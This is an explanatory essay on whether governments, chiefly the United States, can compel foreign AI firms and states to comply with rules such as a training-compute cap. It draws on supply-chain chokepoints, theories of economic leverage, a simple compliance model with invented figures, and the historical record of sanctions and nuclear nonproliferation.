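# Can governments compel AI firms and states abroad to comply? Leverage over allies and over rivals such as China

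## What it means to compel compliance abroad

Governments write their rules on artificial intelligence (AI) for their own territory, but AI firms and their suppliers are spread across three continents. A government that wants a rule to hold everywhere has to reach firms based in other countries. The United States is best placed to try, because most of the leading AI developers and chip designers are based there. The European Union and China have also tried, with different tools. How far any of them can succeed depends partly on law but more on who supplies what to whom.

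A cap on training, the stage at which a model learns from data, would have to bind firms abroad, because a country that adopted it alone would risk falling behind rivals that did not. Training takes vast amounts of compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that AI developers use to train and run their models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime, modelled on a proposed agreement between states, that would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track where new chips go. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that training is more practical to control than use, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a government trying to control its use would have to monitor far smaller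 machines.

A narrower example is a ban on selling a certain chip to a certain buyer. The US government can order Nvidia, the Californian chip designer, to stop selling. To stop a Dutch or Japanese firm, it needs either the help of that firm's government or leverage over the firm itself.

### Writing a rule and enforcing it

International law distinguishes prescriptive jurisdiction, a state's authority to make legal rules, from enforcement jurisdiction, its authority to make people obey them. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, traces the principles governing both to a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice. A French and a Turkish ship had collided on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and the court had to decide whether Turkey could try a French national over the collision. It ruled for Turkey on its president's casting vote. The court also held that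 a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it, and lawyers still accept this with little dispute. It gave states far more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad. Kamminga thinks the court's wording was too permissive and that, judging by state practice, a state needs a sufficient connection to the conduct it wants to regulate.

A state can easily find a legal connection to AI activity abroad. It may regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies, so an American cap on training could cover an American firm's data centre in Abu Dhabi. Under the effects principle, a state may also regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects on its territory. An American court stated this principle in a 1945 case about the aluminium industry, and the European Union has since relied on it in antitrust cases against Apple, Google and others. It would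 seem to cover a foreign model with many users at home. The protective principle applies to threats to a state's essential interests. A government alarmed by a training run abroad would surely invoke it, though the conditions for using it are vague. In practice, as Kamminga puts it, states "pick and choose" among the principles to justify the policies they want.

The EU's power to apply its laws abroad has limits. In 2011 its Court of Justice rejected a challenge by American aviation companies to the reach of the EU's emissions trading scheme, but in 2019 it held that the European "right to be forgotten" did not oblige search engines to remove links outside the EU.

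Rules for foreign firms are hard to enforce because American inspectors cannot enter a data centre in another country, and American police cannot seize its servers, unless the government there agrees. But the US government can act at home against something the foreign firm values. It can fine the firm's American subsidiary, freeze its bank account, refuse a licence for the parts it buys or shut it out of the American market. The foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to some foreign-made goods because American technology or equipment helped make them, depends on this kind of leverage.

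A state can pass a law aimed at foreign firms and still fail to make them comply. In 1982 the United States forbade non-American firms to export oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, to press Moscow over human rights in Poland. In 1996 Congress passed a law to penalise foreign firms that dealt in property Cuba had expropriated. Kamminga reports that other governments protested strongly and adopted "blocking statutes", laws meant to counter such measures, and that Washington eventually suspended enforcement.

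### Four kinds of target

A government's power to compel a firm therefore depends heavily on where the firm is based and where it gets its supplies. A domestic firm, such as OpenAI or Google for the United States, is the easiest to compel. The courts can reach its offices, staff and money, and the government can also regulate its operations abroad because of its nationality.

A firm in an allied state, such as ASML in the Netherlands or SK Hynix in South Korea, answers to its own government. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) counts the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea among the treaty allies with key roles in the AI supply chain. Washington can ask such a government to adopt a matching rule, or it can press the firm directly and risk a quarrel like the one in 1982.

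Other firms operate in host states, which are neither main chip suppliers nor rivals but house data centres running imported AI chips. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the usual examples. Winter-Levy describes such countries as "swing states" with looser ties to Washington and more transactional foreign policies. They badly want American chips, but once the chips arrive, the host government controls the building, the power supply and the police. Some American analysts worry that a host could take over a data centre, as Egypt took over the Suez Canal in 1956.

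The hardest firms to compel are those in a rival state with its own suppliers, such as Huawei or the model developer DeepSeek in China. Their government does not want to help, and domestic suppliers can replace at least part of what foreigners withhold. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might deal with a few states that refuse to cooperate with a cap, but that enough untracked hardware in such states could make the scheme unworkable.

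A single firm can fall under two of these headings. If a Chinese developer rents chips in a third country, Washington can't compel the developer itself but may be able to compel the company renting them out. Such rentals are hard to count, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), a set of estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, excludes them from the Chinese total.

### The supply chain, stage by stage

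An AI chip passes through several countries before anyone trains a model on it. Some stages of this supply chain are chokepoints because so few firms run them that the governments with authority over those firms can cut others off.

The first step in making AI chips is design, and American companies do most of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips supply most of the world's AI compute. Google designs its own chips, and at the end of 2025 it held enough of them to match the computing power of almost 4 million Nvidia H100s, a common unit of comparison. That is close to a fifth of the world total implied by Epoch AI's figures. Two other American companies, AMD and Amazon, also design AI chips. The main Chinese designer is Huawei.

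Chip factories need machines that deposit, etch, inspect and print at microscopic scale. According to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, chipmakers spent $136.2 billion on such equipment in 2025. ASML took $27.5 billion of it, about a fifth. The next four largest suppliers were Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from the United States and Tokyo Electron from Japan. ASML's position is stronger than its share suggests, because it is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

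Nvidia owns no chip factories. Like most chip designers, it pays a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs. That foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC had 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 6% and SMIC of China 5%. These shares cover all contract chipmaking, including older and simpler chips, so they are only a rough guide to AI chips. Barnett writes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips.

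AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. South Korean firms dominate this market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and the American firm Micron at 18%, with no Chinese firm on the list. But in DRAM, the broader class of memory from which manufacturers build these stacks, China's CXMT grew from 4% of the market to 10% in a year.

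Most AI developers rent at least some of their chips from cloud companies. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's figures for the cloud market, which was worth $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026: Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and China's Alibaba 4% each. Those shares cover all cloud services. For AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, but Epoch AI thinks there are too few of them to close the gap.

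American control is much weaker over the models themselves. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China produced 30, double its total for the year before, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on Stanford University's annual AI Index. But in the week to 22 November 2026, six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens (fragments of text) processed through OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests to models from many vendors. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) cautions that these figures exclude traffic on vendors' own services, so they don't measure world market share, and that non-Chinese models remain highly competitive for high-value paid work. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run them.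 Governments cannot cut off the supply once people have copied the files, and even the largest are only about a terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on an ordinary disk.

Customers are the last link in the chain. Chip customers are again largely American. Epoch AI estimates that the same five companies accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025. Customers for finished AI services live everywhere, which gives a large market such as the EU some leverage even though it doesn't make the chips.

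Sorted by country, the chain looks like this:

| Country | What it holds | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most AI chip design, three of the five largest toolmakers, the largest clouds | EUV machines, Taiwanese fabrication, Korean memory |
| Netherlands | All EUV machines | Foreign chipmakers as buyers; AI chips |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron's chipmaking machines | Foreign chipmakers as buyers; AI chips |
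| Taiwan | Three quarters of contract chipmaking | Dutch, American and Japanese machines; American designs to make |
| South Korea | Over 80% of high-bandwidth memory, the second-largest foundry | The same machines; AI chip designers as buyers |
| China | Widely used models, a large body of customers, most of the world's rare earth refining | EUV machines, the most advanced chips and memory |

Dependence is how much a target would lose if cut off from a supplier or market, after using its best substitute, so market share alone doesn't measure it. Amazon has a larger share of the cloud than ASML has of chipmaking equipment, but a customer who loses Amazon can switch to Microsoft, while a chipmaker that loses ASML has no other supplier of EUV machines. For a government, though, Amazon and Microsoft count together, because Washington could cut off access to both with one order. Most of the dependence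 in the table is also mutual. TSMC cannot make its best chips without ASML's machines, and ASML would lose one of its main buyers if TSMC stopped ordering.

### Denying and compelling

A government that holds something others need can use it in two ways. It can deny, which means withholding a good or service from a firm or state regardless of how the target responds. Or it can try to compel, which means making the target do, or stop doing, something the target controls.

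If Washington refuses a licence to ship Nvidia chips to a Chinese developer, it is using denial. The developer does not have to agree to anything, and the measure works to the extent that it keeps the developer from getting the chips or substitutes for them. But if Washington tells the same developer to abandon a training run on chips it already owns, the run will continue unless the developer or Beijing decides to comply.

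Denying China chips is different from compelling its firms to comply. After Washington tightened its controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, official Nvidia exports to China paused, and Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI compute, at least by the chips' rated speed. China's share of the world's compute has still shrunk, so the controls may well have reduced its capacity. But figures on chip ownership do not show whether a Chinese firm would halt a training run at Washington's request.

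A training cap would require governments both to deny access to new chips and to get the owners of existing chips to comply. Governments could keep new chips out of unmonitored data centres, and Barnett considers tracking new production considerably easier than tracking chips that manufacturers have already sold. For chips already in place, governments could withhold only spare parts and replacements, so someone would have to persuade or force the owners to let inspectors in or switch the machines off.

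Governments usually compel compliance by threatening to withhold something. A government might tell a cloud operator in the Gulf to report every large training run or go without next year's chips. The threat works only while the operator still wants the chips and believes it will get them if it complies. Policies of denial therefore conflict with policies of compulsion, because a government cannot bargain with chips it has ruled out selling. Winter-Levy described this split in the American debate in December 2024. Supporters of "control" wanted to keep the best AI technology within a small club of allies, many of them because they expected dramatic gains in AI within a few years. Supporters of "leverage" wanted to sell it more widely in exchange for concessions. A third camp, for "diffusion", feared that any restrictions would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, and pointed to US controls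 on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign space industries grow.

All this concerns dependence, which is different from alliance. An alliance is a political relation in which governments share security commitments and usually some aims. Dependence and alliance often coincide, partly because governments are more willing to let their industries rely on countries they trust. But a country can depend on another without being its ally. The Emirates rely on American chips without a mutual defence treaty with Washington, and China, which is not an American ally, still needs foreign chipmaking machines. The United States depends on a Dutch company for EUV machines, but nobody supposes that this lets the Dutch government dictate American AI policy.

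It is hard to know why an allied government blocks a sale at Washington's request. It may fear losing American parts, share the worry about China, or want to stay on good terms with the country that guarantees its security. If the Dutch cooperated mainly because they shared American aims, their cooperation is a poor guide to what pressure could achieve in Beijing. But if dependence on American parts was the main reason, similar pressure should work on any state that needs American goods badly enough, friendly or not. The Gulf states are a better test of this than the Netherlands because they also depend on American goods but are much less closely allied with Washington.

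## Theories of when dependence gives power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman tried to explain how Nazi Germany had used ordinary trade to gain power over its eastern neighbours. He distinguished two effects. Through the "supply effect", trade strengthens a country directly, because it can import and stockpile what it would need in a conflict. An interest.co.nz commentary attributes today's stockpiling of rare earths and the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors to the same motive. Through the "influence effect", trade gives a country power over its partners, because its government can stop the trade and they would suffer if it did. How much they would suffer depends on what they gain from the trade and how hard it would be to find other buyers and sellers.

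A government that wants this kind of influence therefore has to let its partners benefit substantially from the trade. Germany paid more than world prices for eastern European exports, although Hirschman did not think influence required paying that much. Americans who want to sell AI chips widely in return for concessions reason in much the same way.

Hirschman later thought he had left out how dependent countries react. In *Beyond asymmetry* (2009), an essay first published in 1978, he pointed out that a small country thinks about its dependence on a large one all the time, while the large one has many other concerns. The small country may therefore work harder to escape than the large one works to prevent it.

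The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) that trading partners usually depend on each other, and that power comes from asymmetry in that dependence, because the side that would lose less can more easily threaten to walk away. They called a country "sensitive" if a disruption hurts it before it has had time to adjust, and "vulnerable" if the disruption still hurts after it has adjusted. An AI developer that loses its cloud provider halfway through a training run may lose weeks of work, so it is sensitive. If it can rent similar chips elsewhere the next month, it is not very vulnerable. Dependence, measured as the loss that remains after switching to the best substitute, is close to vulnerability in this sense.

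### Hubs and joint threats

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that a few hubs come to handle most of a global network's traffic because new members tend to join where most others already are. Keohane and Nye had expected such networks to have several centres and to become less lopsided with time. Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

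A government with authority over a network hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Either gives the government power over countries with which it does little direct business. Farrell and Newman distinguish this power from the power that comes from having a large market or from supplying a particular country with something it needs. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponised interdependence as a situation in which an actor's place in a network gives it extra bargaining power.

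A government can exploit a hub on its territory only if it has laws and agencies that let it do so. SWIFT is in Belgium, yet Farrell and Newman report that the EU exercised control over it only when all member states agreed on sanctions, at American urging. Europe had no equivalent of the US Treasury office that runs sanctions. The United States had a similar gap with the internet, since it could oblige its technology companies to hand over data on foreigners but lacked institutions that could make them cut foreigners off.

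American cloud companies' customer records could help Washington see who is training large AI models, and Nvidia's order book shows who is buying its chips. Other parts of the AI industry have no such hub. Farrell and Newman cite oil as a market with too many suppliers for anyone to control from one point, and open-weight models are even harder to control.

A government that controls several hubs can combine them. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, built a mathematical model of this, in which a firm buys inputs from several suppliers and might refuse to pay for them. Suppose it buys from suppliers *j* and *k*. If it cheats *j*, it keeps an amount *x* that it owed, but *j* never sells to it again. The firm pays *j* as long as

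*x* ≤ *β* × [*V*(*j*,*k*) − *V*(*k*)]

where *V*(*j*,*k*) is the value of future business with both suppliers, *V*(*k*) is the value with *k* alone, and *β*, a number between 0 and 1, reduces future profits to their present worth.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the firm could cheat either supplier out of 5. The two sell similar goods, so losing one would cost the firm only 3 in the present value of future profit. The firm would cheat, and both suppliers know this, so neither will fill its order. Losing both suppliers would cost it 20. If a government gets both to cut off any firm that cheats either of them, the firm would gain at most 10 by cheating both and lose 20. It therefore pays both suppliers, so they can safely sell to it.

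This joint threat makes the firm better off, because it can now buy goods that nobody would sell it before. The government can then demand something worth up to the value of the extra trade, such as a payment or a promise not to buy from a rival. Clayton and colleagues call this limit the participation constraint. They prove that a government loses nothing, and may gain, by joining every threat it can.

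They also show why a government might press a firm that matters little in itself. When the United States pushed European companies to stop using Huawei's telecoms equipment, it made the equipment less attractive elsewhere too, because this kind of technology is worth more when others use it. The European firms considered only their own costs, but Washington also considered the effect on countries it could not press directly.

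Power of this kind can serve a common purpose. According to the *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026), a very large country may find it worthwhile to lead in supplying global public goods, and may steer the result towards its own preferences as long as others still gain from taking part. A limit on AI training that every state wanted but none would adopt alone would be such a good.

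In the main version of the model, a firm that refuses a demand goes back to its ordinary dealings with each supplier. The threat to cut off firms that refuse appears only in an appendix. Yet most export controls and sanctions rely on that cruder threat, and it matters most for compelling AI firms abroad.

### Threatening friends and threatening rivals

None of this explains why some targets hold out against enormous losses. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) begins with two cases from the early 1990s. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, United Nations sanctions cost it about half of its pre-war national product, but it gave up no Kuwaiti territory until an American-led coalition drove it out. In the second case, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop the building of new settlements in the occupied territories. The cost was far smaller and nobody threatened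 force, but Israel agreed in August 1992.

Drezner explains the difference between allies and rivals by how much future conflict each side expects. A target that expects more quarrels with the same country worries that giving way now will weaken it next time, by surrendering something useful and showing that it can be pushed. An ally has less reason to worry and can concentrate on the immediate costs. Yet the country making the threat readily threatens adversaries, even when this is expensive for itself, and hesitates to threaten friends.

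Drezner's predictions also depend on the gap between what the two sides would lose from a break in trade. If the target would lose far more, he expects significant concessions from allies and moderate ones from adversaries. If the gap is small, he expects no threat against an ally and only minor concessions from an adversary. He therefore expects adversaries to face many threats but concede little.

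The Israeli case fits the theory imperfectly, because the government that first faced the American terms never accepted them. Yitzhak Shamir's government refused and then lost an election, and his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted. Drezner reports that American and Israeli officials agree that Shamir lost because of the refusal. The theory also implies a selection effect. If governments threaten allies only when they hold a large advantage, their success with allies shows little about what would happen if they pressed for more.

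### Rules that spread through a market

The European Union controls few AI chokepoints apart from ASML, but its market has hundreds of millions of customers. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argues that this market lets the EU export its rules without help from international institutions or other governments. Columbia Law School's account of the article, also titled *The Brussels Effect*, distinguishes this from coercion by threats or sanctions because the rules spread through the market.

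Bradford gives five conditions:

- The market must be large enough that foreign firms do not want to leave it.
- The government needs regulatory capacity, which *Even Giants* (2022) defines as the ability to "formulate, monitor, and enforce" rules. A big market with weak regulators has little influence.
- It must be willing to make strict rules, since a firm that meets the strictest standard usually meets the others too.
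- The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away. Capital can leave for another jurisdiction, but consumers mostly stay where they are.
- The firm's conduct must be hard to divide between markets, so that keeping a lower standard elsewhere is not, in the words of the encyclopedia entry *Brussels effect*, "economically, legally or technically practical".

A firm will obey a rule in Europe if the first four conditions hold, and will follow it elsewhere if the last one holds too. A rule about how developers train models would probably spread beyond Europe, because few companies could afford to train a separate frontier model for each market. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI might not, because a developer can add the notice for European users alone. A Chinese laboratory with no European customers would have no commercial reason to follow either rule.

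### A condition for compliance

In most of these accounts, a target compares what it would lose by giving way with what it would lose by refusing. In its simplest form, it complies when

*C* < *p* × (*L* − *S*)

*C* is what the target would lose by complying, including sales, any weakening of its position in later disputes, and any punishment from its own government. *L* is what the target would lose if it were cut off and had no substitute. *S* is the part of that loss that its best substitute would prevent, so *L* − *S* is its dependence. *p* is the target's estimate of the probability that the other government will carry out the threat if the target refuses.

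Compliance also has to end the threat reliably. If the target thinks there is a probability *q* that it will lose its supplies even after doing as asked, then complying costs *C* plus *q* × (*L* − *S*), and the condition becomes

*C* < (*p* − *q*) × (*L* − *S*)

When *q* is as high as *p*, no threat works, however large the loss, because complying does not make the target less likely to suffer it. A government raises *q* if it is known for adding new demands after each concession, or if it might tighten its controls anyway for its own reasons.

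Suppose an allied toolmaker builds chipmaking machines with American parts. The figures here and below are invented. Washington asks the firm to stop selling one type of machine to China, which would cost it $2 billion a year in profit. Without American parts it would lose $10 billion a year, but parts from other suppliers would save $4 billion of that, so its dependence is $6 billion. The firm thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington will cut it off if it refuses and a 10% chance that Washington will do so even if it complies. The right-hand side is (0.5 − 0.1) × $6 billion, or $2.4 billion, which is more than $2 billion, so the firm complies. If it thought the chance of being cut off despite complying was 20%, the right-hand side would fall to $1.8 billion and it would refuse, although its need for American parts had not changed.

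If the firm's own government shares the American worry about China and offers to make up most of the lost sales, the cost of complying falls to $0.5 billion. Even a threat with a 20% chance of being carried out would then be enough to make the firm comply, since 0.1 × $6 billion is $0.6 billion. To outsiders, the firm would look as if it had given way to heavy pressure.

### Goods already withheld

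A Chinese laboratory that cannot legally buy the best American chips is in a different position. Suppose it still uses some older American chips and rents others abroad, and Washington threatens to cut off both unless it abandons a large training run. Abandoning the run would cost the laboratory $5 billion. Losing the chips would cost it $3 billion, but Chinese substitutes would reduce that loss to $1 billion. The laboratory therefore continues the run, even if it is certain that Washington will carry out the threat if it refuses and keep its word if it complies.

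The best chips would be worth $7 billion a year to the laboratory, on top of what it can do with Chinese ones, but it goes without them whether or not it complies. For these chips *p* and *q* are both 1, so *p* − *q* is zero and they add nothing to the threat. The ban may still slow the laboratory down, but by imposing it Washington gave up the leverage these chips could have provided for further demands.

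Washington could offer to sell the chips again. If the laboratory thinks the chips will arrive with probability *r* after it complies, the offer is worth *r* × $7 billion. For the offer to succeed, this amount plus the remaining $1 billion threat must exceed $5 billion, so *r* must be above four sevenths, or about 57%.

Such offers are rarer than one might expect. Drezner's *The trouble with carrots* (1999) gives two main reasons: governments often cannot see whether the other side has kept its promise, and no court can force it to. In his 1997 example, the United States detected unusual seismic activity in the Kara Sea and accused Russia of a secret nuclear test. Washington maintained the accusation for several months before outside experts concluded that the signals could not have come from a nuclear blast. A government checking whether an AI laboratory had stopped training would face the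 same problem, with less evidence than seismic monitoring provides.

The exchange is also rarely simultaneous, and once one side has what it wanted, it may have little reason to do its part. Washington could reduce this risk by selling chips in instalments and stopping if the laboratory resumed the run, but it could not get back the chips already delivered. Drezner adds that governments are reluctant to strengthen a country they expect to quarrel with again. With adversaries, they tend to try threats first and offer something only when the threats have failed. The same concern applies to selling chips, because better chips would help the laboratory with its next training run.

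### When the substitute improves

Substitutes tend to improve, especially when a buyer fears losing its supplier. Suppose the toolmaker's alternative parts improve enough each year to cut the potential loss by another $0.8 billion. Everything else stays the same, including the 50% and 10% probabilities.

| Year | Loss saved by substitutes | Dependence | Dependence × (*p* − *q*) | Decision at a cost of $2 billion |
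|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $2.40 billion | Complies |
| 1 | $4.8 billion | $5.2 billion | $2.08 billion | Complies |
| 2 | $5.6 billion | $4.4 billion | $1.76 billion | Refuses |
| 3 | $6.4 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.44 billion | Refuses |

The firm stops complying once its dependence falls below $5 billion (the $2 billion cost divided by 0.4), even though losing American parts would still hurt it. Washington could keep the firm complying for longer by making its threat more believable. If the firm saw a 70% chance of being cut off for refusing, it would comply through year 3. If it was certain that it would be cut off for refusing and left alone for complying, it would comply through year 4. If Washington instead asked for less, so that the demand cost the firm only $1 billion, the firm would comply through year 4 at the original odds.

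An offer loses value in the same way. If better Chinese chips reduced what American chips were worth to the laboratory from $7 billion to $6 billion, an offer with a 60% chance of being honoured would be worth $3.6 billion. Adding the $1 billion threat would bring the total to $4.6 billion, so the laboratory would turn down a deal it would have accepted a year earlier.

Dependence does not have to shrink if American parts improve as fast as competing ones, because switching to a substitute would then offset no more of the loss from a cutoff than before. The pace of substitution also depends partly on how governments use their leverage. Farrell and Newman write that the American decision to exclude ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm, from global supply chains appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. They think allies could damage American leverage more than rivals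 could, because allies are more likely to control important hubs or be able to build alternatives. This fits Hirschman's later view that dependent countries try to escape their dependence, and it suggests that a government should save its threats for the demands it cares about most.

### Hidden costs and divided targets

Nobody outside the toolmaker knows what complying would cost it or how good its substitutes are, and the firm may know only roughly. It has good reason to exaggerate both. Washington has reason to sound more determined than it is. Its resolve depends on how much carrying out the threat would hurt Americans who vote and lobby, including the parts makers who would lose a customer and any chip designers who would have to wait longer for their chips. When President George H. W. Bush withheld the loan guarantees from Israel, he angered one of the strongest foreign policy lobbies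 in the country, as Drezner notes. A less determined president might have given up.

The target may also be several decision-makers rather than one. A Chinese laboratory might want to accept an American offer that Beijing forbids. It would then have to weigh how Beijing might punish it and its managers for complying, and that punishment could easily be worse than any commercial loss. When the target is a government, the people who suffer from a cut-off are often not those who decide whether to comply. Ordinary Iraqis bore most of the harm from the sanctions, and Drezner thinks the sanctions, if anything, strengthened Saddam Hussein's rule.

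The best evidence on these hidden quantities is how governments and firms have behaved under pressure in the past, but that record overrepresents failed threats. A successful threat may never become public, because the target gives in before it is carried out, while a failed one can lead to years of visible sanctions. Drezner criticizes researchers for concentrating on well-known disputes between adversaries and overlooking quieter successes among allies.

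## Past coercion: sanctions statistics, Cold War and nuclear cases

Researchers have estimated how often economic pressure works by listing past cases and counting the successes. The success rates they report range from about 6% to 56%, partly because they study different cases and partly because they define success differently.

### Counting successes

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) analyses 174 cases. The 1990 edition, which listed 115 cases since 1914, became the main evidence for optimism about sanctions. The researchers scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. Forty of the 115 cases passed, or about 35%. A case could pass even if the sanctions made only a "modest" contribution alongside something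 else, such as a military threat.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted five. Pape counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demands after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation for the concession was more credible. Of the other 35 cases, Pape judged that force had decided 18, eight had produced no meaningful concession, six were commercial disputes, such as quarrels over compensation for seized property, and three were unclear. Pape also removed 30 entries from the full list because they were duplicates or did not involve sanctions, which left five successes in 85 cases.

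Some of these judgments are debatable. When Britain and France withdrew from the Suez Canal zone in 1956, the original study credited American economic pressure. Pape credits a Soviet nuclear threat, although Britain was also short of dollars and Washington was blocking the loans it needed. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who worked on the original study, disputed the recount, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Pape was asking whether sanctions can replace force, so he counts a case decided by both as a failure for sanctions. A government deciding whether to add sanctions to its other pressure might reasonably count the same case as a success.

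Pape also excludes embargoes meant only to keep military goods from an adversary, because they do not depend on what the adversary does. He would exclude most American chip controls on China for the same reason.

A larger dataset, TIES, covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. It includes 567 threats that no government carried out, and nearly half of the cases are trade disputes (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014, *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005*). The United States was the main country applying pressure in 48% of all cases. The success rate depends heavily on whether negotiated settlements count as successes, since the side applying the pressure usually gives something up too.

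| Count | What counts as success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues, 1990 edition | A broadly positive result to which sanctions contributed at least modestly | 40 of 115 | 35% |
| Pape | A significant concession with no better explanation | 5 of 85 | 6% |
| Morgan and colleagues, known outcomes only | The target gave in, fully or partly | 384 of 1,024 | 37.5% |
| Morgan and colleagues, known outcomes only | The target gave in, or the two sides settled | 576 of 1,024 | 56% |

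Sanctions bring some meaningful change in about 40% of cases, according to the academic consensus cited in *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS. Some of the failures were sanctions that nobody expected to work. An essay in Cato Unbound gives the example of the mild sanctions on China after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, which may have satisfied public outrage but were unlikely to change Chinese policy.

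Pape found no statistically significant relation between a target's economic loss and its willingness to concede. Of the eight targets that lost most, only Nepal, under pressure from India in 1989, clearly gave in. In TIES, sanctions by several countries succeeded 51% of the time on the stricter definition, compared with 31% for sanctions by one country. That favours coalitions, though governments may also find it easier to form a coalition behind a demand that the target can accept.

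All these researchers treat a country as the target. TIES includes a case of Washington pressing a German company over its sales to Russia only if Washington also demands something of the German government. The statistics therefore provide little evidence about pressure on firms.

### Threats that never become sanctions

In TIES, 262 of the 576 successes came at the threat stage, so a study that counted only imposed sanctions would miss them.

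Even TIES omits some threats that worked. American law, for example, threatens penalties against any country that explodes a nuclear device, but Morgan and colleagues open a case only when a country breaks such a law. They reasoned that most countries never intended to break it, so counting them all would greatly exaggerate the power of threats. The rule is sensible, but it also leaves out any government that wanted a bomb and gave up the idea for fear of the penalties.

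This can badly distort a success rate. Suppose ten governments consider building nuclear weapons, and the threat of sanctions dissuades seven. The other three expect sanctions but go ahead anyway, and none stops once sanctions begin. The record would show no successes in three attempts, although the policy had prevented seven weapons programmes.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that the threat of sanctions deterred some countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws requiring penalties for countries that sought nuclear weapons, and Washington began to impose them regularly. If governments anticipated these penalties, those with the most to lose should have stopped launching new programmes. The countries that still launched them would be those least exposed to American pressure, so sanctions against them would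 usually fail.

Miller tested this on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The results fit the argument, since more dependent countries were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the threat was credible. Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), attributes dependence on the United States to trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country. According to a Brown University profile of Miller, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades after.

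Sanctions did much worse against programmes already under way, stopping three of 22. Matthew Fuhrmann reports this figure in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of the book.

Troops and aid are also signs of an alliance, and a country under American protection has less need for its own bomb. But many of these countries already had American protection before the 1970s, so protection alone does not easily explain why dependence mattered more afterwards. Other changes came at about the same time. Fuhrmann points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and that its effects are hard to separate from those of the American laws, although Miller does account for which countries had ratified it. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, mentions the group of nuclear suppliers that began restricting exports in the mid-1970s. Miller has good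 evidence that threats deterred some governments, but it cannot show how many programmes they prevented.

### Four nuclear programmes

South Korea began work towards a nuclear bomb in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of its troops. It arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which would have let it extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would jeopardize financing for a power reactor and the wider security relationship. Canada, which was selling South Korea another reactor, also applied pressure. South Korea cancelled the plant in early 1976, before anyone imposed sanctions. Pape counts this as one of the five successes but concedes that the reasons for the decision are unclear.

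Taiwan took longer to comply. It promised in 1976 to stop reprocessing but carried on, so Pape counts the case as a failure. The United States made stricter demands in 1977. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of renewed weapons work, and the United States then got Taiwan to close its research reactor permanently. Fuhrmann, following Miller, counts the pressure as successful. Both codings are defensible, since Taiwan broke its first promise but eventually gave up the programme.

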